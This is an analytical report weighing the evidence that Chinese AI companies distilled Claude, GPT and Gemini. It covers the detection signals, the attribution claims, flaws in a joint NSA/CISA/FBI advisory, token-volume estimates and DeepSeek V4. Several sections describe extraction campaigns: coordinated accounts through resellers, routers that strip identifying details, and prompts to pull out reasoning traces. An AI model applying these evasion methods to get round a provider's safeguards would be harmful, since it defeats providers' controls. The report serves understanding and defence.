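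Many of the warning signs in public reports are better evidence of resale than of training. A reseller with no distillers among its customers would probably still have accounts with shared payment details, similar registrations and usage that reaches the limit immediately after sign-up. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Anthropic developed a system to fingerprint account abuse in Asian time zones and has since said it will remove it. Such a system could flag a student in Shanghai as easily as a laboratory, so location is no better as evidence of training.

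The content of the prompts is more useful. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of prompts on a few subjects, highly repetitive structures, and tasks that match what a model developer needs for training. Its example was a prompt asking for expert data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning". One such request is harmless, but Anthropic described variations arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. SecureWorld reported that the September advisory describes thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

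Legitimate customers can also send repetitive prompts. An insurer might run one template over a million claims, and a research group might send thousands of test questions to compare models. SecureWorld warned that automated checks could mistake such customers for distillers, or miss real distillers among them. But the insurer would normally use its own corporate account, and its prompts would contain insurance claims. It would have little reason to spread them across hundreds of false identities, or to ask Claude to score another model's answers against a rubric, as Anthropic said DeepSeek's accounts did. A provider has much stronger evidence of distillation when it finds scoring prompts like these coordinated across many accounts, and stronger still if the timing matches a rival's development schedule. Anthropic reported this kind of match for MiniMax, whose accounts redirected nearly half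 their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

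## The evidence that Chinese companies did it

To show that a Chinese company copied Claude, an accuser needs evidence that the company controlled the accounts behind the suspicious requests, used them to collect training material, and then trained a model on it. Anthropic and OpenAI can find much of the evidence for the first two points in their own records, but they can't see the training, which takes place on the Chinese company's computers. Everyone else has to rely on what the accusers publish, plus the finished model if the Chinese company releases it.

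### DeepSeek R1 and the first suspicions

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released its V3 model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says R1 seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. American laboratories had invested far more, and an intense debate followed about how DeepSeek had done it.

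OpenAI suspected distillation. It opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had observed people "allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek" taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, Just Security wrote. Data taken then could have gone into both V3 and R1. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so it was not a disinterested source, and the downloads don't show how the data was used. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence, as Nolan reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025).

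David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, went further than either company. He told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", according to the Taipei Times. He spoke within days of R1's release. It isn't clear whether he meant evidence the government had gathered or what OpenAI had told it.

Some American policy advocates have since treated the matter as settled. In House testimony in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. That is a weak admission, because "external data" could mean answers from another company's model, but also web pages or work by hired experts.

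The only public evidence from January 2025 is therefore a single observation of traffic by Microsoft, which outsiders could not inspect. It gave OpenAI good reason to investigate DeepSeek, but it was weak evidence that R1 was a copy.

### OpenAI's letter and Google's unnamed attacker

In a letter to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI reported activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", as quoted by Defense One. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, the Taipei Times reported. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically.

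The link to employees is the strongest part of the letter because it ties the accounts to people, not just to a country. But Bloomberg's report doesn't explain how OpenAI made the link or how many accounts and prompts it covered. Both behaviours could also be innocent. Engineers at any AI company write code to query rivals' models, for instance to compare test scores, and users in mainland China need an indirect route to reach OpenAI at all.

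The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI's letter accused other Chinese model developers and university laboratories as well as DeepSeek. OpenAI wrote that their use of its models would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors through distillation. This careful wording describes what the models' answers would be useful for, and OpenAI can't establish much more than that from its records.

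At about the same time, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract Gemini's chain of thought, and said similar attempts had increased over the previous year. Google did not identify who was behind the campaign, as CNAS acknowledged.

People have still cited Google's disclosure as evidence against Chinese companies. Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate the day before the White House memo, described all three companies' disclosures as about Chinese firms. CNAS contradicted itself by writing, later in the same report, that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities "with high confidence". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, was more careful and mentioned Chinese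 laboratories only when describing Anthropic's figures. Google's disclosure is good evidence that somebody runs campaigns of this sort, but it adds nothing to the case against any Chinese company until Google says who ran them.

### Anthropic names three companies

Toner described Anthropic's post of 23 February as the most detailed of the three reports the companies have published. Its headline figures of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts combine three campaigns of very different sizes. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, for about 1%.

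Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence". It compared IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), the technical details attached to each request, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The decisive evidence was different for each campaign.

Anthropic said it used request metadata to trace the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek to specific researchers there. The accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Besides asking Claude to grade answers, they requested "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Such answers would be useful mainly to companies that have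 to satisfy Chinese censors, but there are dozens of those, so the requests alone don't identify DeepSeek.

Anthropic said the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. If a senior engineer's name or handle appeared in the requests, it would be hard to blame an unrelated customer of the same reseller. But Anthropic didn't publish the metadata or explain what matched, so outsiders can't tell whether it found something distinctive, such as a username, or something common, such as a city and a job title.

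The case against MiniMax rests on timing as well as metadata. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and later compared the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. The switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours was part of the same campaign. The timing connects the queries to a particular product, which IP addresses can't do. Outsiders could repeat the comparison if Anthropic published the dates of the traffic, but it has published only its conclusion.

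Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the post "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But the post gave the public only a set of counts, a description of each campaign and one sample prompt, which Anthropic says only approximates the real ones. Anthropic also shared technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and "relevant authorities", so American officials may have been able to check some of its findings before Kratsios wrote his memo. None of the three Chinese companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the post.

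Anthropic also had a policy interest in making the accusation, since it argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which it has long supported. That interest is a reason to want to see the underlying records, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic made them up. Anthropic named three companies and tied two of the campaigns to their staff, and other providers could easily have contradicted an invented story. The evidence that people at these companies controlled the accounts looks fairly strong, even though it is second-hand. The evidence that they were collecting training data is also decent, since there are few other reasons to have Claude grade thousands of answers. The claim that the companies used this data in their finished models is an inference, although a natural one.

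CNAS also noted from the post that the three companies wanted different capabilities but seemed to follow a similar playbook, which it said suggested "sustained, possibly coordinated efforts". A simpler explanation is that the companies bought access from the same transfer stations. These resellers set up the accounts, spread out the traffic and replace banned accounts, so their customers will look alike to Anthropic.

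### Alibaba and Kimi K3

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that around the time of the April memo, Anthropic publicly accused a much larger company, Alibaba, of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude. Alibaba is the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models. If Anthropic was measuring size in exchanges, Alibaba's campaign would have to exceed the 13 million it had counted for MiniMax. American agencies later dated Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, before Anthropic's February post, which doesn't mention Alibaba. Perhaps Anthropic hadn't yet found the campaign, or hadn't traced it to Alibaba.

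Kratsios had avoided naming a company in April, but on 22 July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, to train Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that he also described a "sophisticated" system for getting around Anthropic's restrictions, though it misdates the accusation to June.

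The day after the accusation, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers were pointing to the lack of evidence, and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations. The objection about evidence was fair, but the innovations don't answer the charge, because a model can have an original design and still have been trained on Claude's answers.

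Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Kratsios made his accusation 43 days later, when outside researchers were already discussing K3. In that time Moonshot would have had to collect Fable 5's answers, clean them, train K3 on them and test the result. Six weeks is tight but workable for the last stages of training, when a developer teaches an existing model to reason or write code better. It is much too short for K3 to have gained most of its knowledge from Fable 5. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot probably used Fable 5 to improve a model it had already largely built.

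### The September advisory

The government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. StepFun is a Shanghai start-up, and Z.AI is the company formerly known as Zhipu. The models included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

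The agencies listed the models each company used and what it wanted from them. The entry for Z.AI is based on SecureWorld's summary of the advisory.

| Company | Period given | American models listed | Said to have helped build |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 entries, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | R1 and V3, including written reasoning, legal work and question answering |
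| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, from GPT-3 to Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 (with GPT-4o data) and Kimi K3 (with Fable 5 data) |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 | Qwen, including software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus and three Gemini models | M2, including reasoning and software engineering |
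| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine versions of Claude and GPT | Step 4's coding and its ability to carry out tasks |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

The agencies concluded that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop their models, citing the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale measures how much data a company collected, and the importance of that data depends on what else went into the model and how the model would have turned out without it. If Anthropic's count is anywhere near complete, DeepSeek sent Claude fewer than an eightieth as many requests as MiniMax did, yet the agencies described all six companies in the same terms.

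The agencies offer little evidence that a reader can check. In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they cite only DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which they use to dispute the company's stated training costs. Several of the best details had already appeared in Anthropic's February post, including the request that Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. The agencies may have taken those two details from Anthropic, so the advisory doesn't independently confirm them.

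Other details are harder to explain that way. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe central systems that route requests to many models and providers, software that strips identifying information from the requests, and a method of choosing routes by price. They also mention "quality evaluation frameworks" that the companies use to check whether an American provider has started giving them worse answers. Anthropic can see requests arrive, but it can't normally see how the sender chose the route or tests the replies. This suggests that the government had another source, perhaps intercepted communications or a person inside one of the companies. That is only a guess, but it is the best reason to think the agencies knew something in September that Anthropic hadn't already told the public.

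### Models that did not exist yet

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek distilled the 12 models listed for it "to train their R1 and V3 models", but most of the 12 came out after R1, which the agencies said was released in early 2025.

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
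| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At least nine of the 12 could not have contributed to the January 2025 version of R1 or to the original V3. Three of them also fall outside the agencies' dates for the campaign, "late 2024 to mid-2025".

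The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" as names for whole families of models. DeepSeek released a new version of V3 in March 2025 and of R1 in May. V3.1 followed in August and V3.2 in December, and V3.2 remained the version to beat until V4 arrived in April 2026, as Agent Phenomenology's *Observatory* shows. If so, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list to train some version of V3. One of the links has a little outside support. Some developers claimed in mid-2025 that the updated R1 had drawn on Gemini, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

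MiniMax's entry has the same fault, which makes the explanation more convincing. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax has since released several updates under the M2 name.

Even so, the agencies made a mistake somewhere. Either the campaign continued past mid-2025, as it must have if "V3" includes the versions from late 2025, or GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't belong on the list. The agencies do not seem to have corrected or explained the mistake. On NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page, which ran to 23 November 2026, the advisory still had its original date and no update marked, although other documents there were marked as updated.

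The error matters most for the first suspicions about DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, released in December 2024. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly one small model on the list could have supplied data for V3. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 seemed to match. Most of the listed models came out after R1, so the advisory does little to confirm those suspicions.

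Moonshot's list has different problems. CyberScoop counted 18 American models on it, but two entries, "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", are the official name and the nickname of the same Google image model. Another entry is GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and a leading laboratory would have learned little from it in 2025.

The oddest entry is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and train on. The agencies list it among the models Moonshot distilled from in a campaign they call malicious. Its presence suggests that somebody took an inventory of the American models Moonshot used for any purpose and labelled it as distillation. Such an inventory could come from a company's internal software, and so could be quite good evidence that Moonshot used the models, though weaker evidence of what it used each one for.

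The list could still be broadly right despite its wrong dates and duplicate entries, and Anthropic had separately accused four of the six companies. But given these errors, the model-by-model detail is not a sign of careful checking.

### What Chinese developers say themselves

Evidence from the Chinese side is valuable because it doesn't depend on the accusers. In June, CNAS recommended that analysts study how Chinese developers discuss distillation, and gave two examples. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, had urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". Zhang Chi, a former engineer at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had seemed to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. CNAS presented Wang's remark as an implied admission about American models, which is possible, but the sentence it quoted doesn't mention distillation or America.

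In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese documents that bears on how openly developers in China practise distillation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that distilled o1 in 2024 was open about it, and published its method, data and results. Open practice would weaken the memo's description of distillation as "surreptitious" but would not contradict it, because an engineer can discuss the technique freely with colleagues in China and still hide from Anthropic when using it.

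Documents like these can make accusations against particular companies easier to believe by showing that distillation is normal in the industry, but they can't show who ran a given set of accounts. Many will describe distillation that nobody objects to, since Chinese developers can freely train on open-weight models such as Qwen and R1. A document supports the memo's accusation only if it identifies a closed American model as the teacher and the developer had no permission to train on that model's answers.

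### What Beijing knew and what it ordered

In his memo, Kratsios placed the culprits in China but didn't say whether the Chinese government was involved. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability of about 55% to 80%. If the word has that meaning here, the agencies saw about a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government didn't know.

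Awareness also proves little, because by February 2026 any official in Beijing who followed the news knew about the allegation. Sacks had accused DeepSeek on television in January 2025, and Anthropic had since named three companies in public. The agencies' claim would mean more if the government knew from the beginning, or knew details that only the companies could have supplied, but the advisory's wording doesn't distinguish either case from learning about it in the news. SecureWorld noted that the agencies present awareness as an inference and offer no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the activity.

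The Next Web summed up the wording as "awareness, not direction". CyberScoop said political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but didn't direct it, though the wording doesn't support the claim of encouragement. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, had gone much further in February, when he called DeepSeek's conduct part of a Chinese Communist Party playbook to "steal, copy, and kill". He was responding to OpenAI's letter, whose reported contents concern DeepSeek's employees, not the party.

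The case for state direction relies mostly on the companies' ties to the state. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and American officials who say that DeepSeek has willingly supported military and intelligence work. This gives Washington good reason to worry about where copied capabilities end up, but it shows only that the military is a customer, and the military could buy DeepSeek's products without having told the company how to make them. DeepSeek's requests for censorship-safe answers don't establish state direction either. Chinese law obliges AI companies to control what their chatbots say about politics, so DeepSeek needed such material whether or not any official had told it to use Claude.

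Proving that the Chinese government directed the companies would require something like an order, a budget or a record of officials choosing targets, and no accuser has published anything of the kind. Commercial motives adequately explain the companies' actions, since each was short of advanced chips and competing with the others for the same customers.

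## How much a rival model gains, and the case of DeepSeek V4

Kratsios wrote that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". Anyone can easily compare a Chinese model's scores and prices with an American model's. Working out how much distillation contributed is much harder, because the Chinese company also designed the model, gathered other data and ran its own training.

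The most direct way to measure the gain from distillation is to train a model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled answers and once without them. If the version trained on Claude's answers scored 60 on a programming test and the other version scored 55, the answers would be worth five points on that test. CNAS explained that no outsider can do this for a leading Chinese model because an analyst would need the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are scattered across several American companies' systems. Training at that scale would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Chinese developers could run a small version of the test, but publishing the result would mean admitting to the distillation.

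Comparing finished models doesn't solve the problem. CNAS noted that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. Distillation could cause this, because programming skill may be easier to extract. But a company with few chips might also use them for the skills that customers pay for, and the scores would look the same.

### Counting the tokens

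Without a direct test, analysts have relied on the volume of data. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February, Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 160 to 400 billion and roughly matches his estimate. Lambert is an experienced model builder, but his assumption is a guess because Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges.

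CNAS compared this total with the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research organisation Epoch AI had put at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS wrote that the extracted tokens would exceed that figure "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens. That is 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, a large multiple but only about one order of magnitude.

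But the companies did not take equal amounts. Lambert meant his estimate to cover only Moonshot and MiniMax, and Anthropic, which counted each company separately, reported a very different figure for DeepSeek.

| Company | Exchanges counted in February | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Compared with R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
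| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times |

DeepSeek's share may therefore be smaller than the dataset it was supposed to far exceed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a lower estimate for R1's data of about 4 billion tokens, based on 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, and DeepSeek's share falls just short of that too. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible" effect on its next model and probably came from a small team. But he thought the Claude data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training at MiniMax and Moonshot, because his own team had fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens and would have considered ten times as much reasonable.

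These figures could be too low because they cover only what Anthropic had detected on its own systems by February. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. That is nearly seven times the February count and, at Lambert's rate, comes to 230 to 575 billion tokens.

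The figures could also overstate how much training data the companies obtained. Lambert pointed out that developers often use many tokens to have a stronger model clean up existing data, and keep only a few of them. A request to grade an answer might contain 10,000 tokens and yield a single score. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in September of "billions of tokens" taken from all the American companies together, which suggests the total was not in the hundreds of billions.

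### What the experiments show

Some of the best evidence on what distillation can do comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compiled the results. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
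| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which is harder. A buyer who saw only the MATH scores would think the two models were fairly close. This supports the memo's point about "select benchmarks", at least for small students.

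Epoch AI estimated that reaching the student models' GPQA scores without distillation would have taken several times as much computing power, and reaching their MATH scores hundreds of times as much or more. It found the gap between the two suspicious, so it looked for students that had kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI also considered OpenAI's "mini" models, which it thinks have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

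Epoch AI guessed from this "patchy" evidence that distillation lets a developer approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. By Epoch AI's estimate, distillation would narrow the gap considerably but not close it.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 also describes something closer to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers and another by large-scale reinforcement learning, with no teacher. The distilled copy solved 72.6% of the AIME problems and the other copy 47.0%. For a model of that size, learning from a strong teacher was cheaper and worked better than learning by trial and error. The comparison is a limited guide to the accusations, because DeepSeek owned the teacher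 and could use its full reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning of their models.

Training on another model's answers can also make a model worse. The average score of the Olmo team's model fell when the team trained it further on a stronger model's answers, and Lambert wrote that researchers have often seen models get unexpectedly worse this way. Making a rival's answers useful therefore takes research.

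A distilled model can sometimes outperform its teacher, though Kratsios wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lambert gave the example of Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model that was for a time better than Anthropic's larger Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), published the day after the memo, gives the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A developer can combine several teachers with its own training, so the resulting model isn't limited to what any one teacher can do.

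### The sceptics' case

Sceptics accept that Chinese laboratories distil, but doubt that it explains much of the finished model's ability, because the largest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly serves as a "cold start", giving a model reasonable habits before reinforcement learning begins. Another model's answers don't show where the student model's reasoning goes wrong, so they are a poor substitute for its own attempts. Zyphra distils too, and the researcher suspected that Chinese laboratories do it mainly because it is far cheaper than hiring people to write examples.

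Lambert made a similar argument later in the year in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Ben Thompson had written that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert replied that models as expensive as Claude Fable 5 cost too much to use as graders at the scale reinforcement learning requires, and that the gain would be small. He thought distillation was most useful when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of worked examples. The developer then spends a long time generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning. The best teacher for the early stage is often a smaller, less famous model, so the developer may not need Claude. Lambert also thought Fable 5 had come out too late to affect Kimi K3, which contradicts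 both Kratsios's accusation in July and the September advisory.

This is a good argument against treating distillation as the whole explanation, but a small contribution from distillation early in training can have a large effect later. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each with a one in a thousand chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.6%. When all 16 fail, they get the same score, and training has nothing to reinforce. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance of at least one success rises to about 81%, and the model can start to learn by itself. CNAS made the same point without the numbers, writing that a fine-tuned model can solve more of the practice problems and so learns from harder examples. Most of the rise in the final score might therefore come from reinforcement learning that would have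 stalled without the distilled examples.

CNAS also argued that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market to keep paying for distillation if it did not work. This is persuasive evidence that the companies find it worthwhile, but not that the benefit is large, because access is cheap and even a slight improvement may repay the cost. CNAS further argued that China has relatively few firms selling expert-written data and practice tasks, so its developers probably rely on American models instead.

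Some companies may benefit more from distillation than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent laboratories are desperate for good data, while those inside large technology groups can draw on the groups' other businesses. The article supported this by noting that Anthropic had not accused any of the large groups, but Anthropic later accused Alibaba. The general point could still hold, since a company can distil heavily without depending on distillation.

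The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies build their models. Lambert, writing in February about three of them, would not call it even "a crucial factor" in the later stages of their training. The September disclosures did not settle the disagreement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measured how much distillation matters to China's AI industry.

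### DeepSeek V4: the model

On 24 April, the day after the memo, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its first major new model since the one that started the dispute. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two open-weight models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained them on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens respectively. Even the highest estimate of what DeepSeek took from Claude, 3.75 billion tokens, is only about 0.01% of either total. Those tokens could still have affected the models, because a small amount of well-chosen data matters much more in fine-tuning than in the first phase of training.

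Distillation is central to how DeepSeek says it built V4, but the teachers it describes were its own. The company first made more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and programming. It fine-tuned each on "high-quality, domain-specific data" and then improved it by reinforcement learning. Finally, it trained a single student to match the specialists, by minimising

$$L = \sum_i w_i \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_{i,k}}$$

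at each step of answers that the student itself had written. Here $q_k$ is the probability the student gives to token $k$, $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that specialist $i$ gives it, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. If a student is evenly split between two tokens and its only teacher prefers one of them nine to one, the loss is 0.51. It falls to zero when they agree.

DeepSeek calculated this over its whole vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, which required the teachers' full probabilities. Claude and GPT don't give customers those probabilities, so neither could have been a teacher at this stage. Their outputs could have been used earlier, to fine-tune the specialists, because DeepSeek doesn't identify the source of that data. DeepSeek also trained the models on tasks graded against written rubrics. Anthropic had accused it of using Claude for rubric-based grading, but DeepSeek says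 V4 did this grading itself, and rubrics are too common to be evidence of copying.

Much of V4's improvement seems to have come from sources other than distillation. Before any fine-tuning, V4-Pro scored 55.2 on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 28.3 for its predecessor, V3.2. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most tests with fewer than half as many parameters. DeepSeek credited better architecture, data and training methods, though the better data could in principle include some of Claude's answers. With very long inputs, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 did and a tenth of the working memory, savings that DeepSeek's engineers could not have learned just by imitating Claude's answers. All these figures are DeepSeek's own measurements.

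### Huawei's part in V4

News coverage of V4 concentrated on its use of Chinese chips. DeepSeek says in its technical report that it used both Nvidia hardware and Huawei's Ascend processors to test a method for overlapping calculation with communication between chips. Baptista and Wang reported for Reuters that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used for training. Huawei said its chips had handled part of V4-Flash's training, according to a second Reuters report by Baptista, but did not say the same of the much larger V4-Pro. V4 therefore shows that Huawei's chips can run a leading Chinese model, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek could have trained its best model without Nvidia's.

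### How good and how cheap V4 was

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested V4-Pro that month. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 appeared to match Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

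| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, non-public set) | 79% | 63% | 46% | not reported |

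V4 trails GPT-5.5 by at most 7 points on the first three tests and by 33 to 39 points on the others, none of which DeepSeek had reported. CAISI belongs to the same administration that issued the memo, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. Its findings fit the memo's phrase "select benchmarks" very well.

They don't show that distillation was the reason. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pattern of scores as V4, and OpenAI made that model itself. When a test is so easy that every good model scores above 85%, it can't separate the best from the rest, and any weaker model will look better on it than on harder tests. Companies everywhere also like to publish results from the tests their models do well on.

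DeepSeek wrote that V4's reasoning was about three to six months behind the best American models. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 gave no evidence that China was catching up. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. V4 was therefore about as far behind as a leading Chinese model normally is. The gap might have been wider without distillation, but we can't tell from its size alone.

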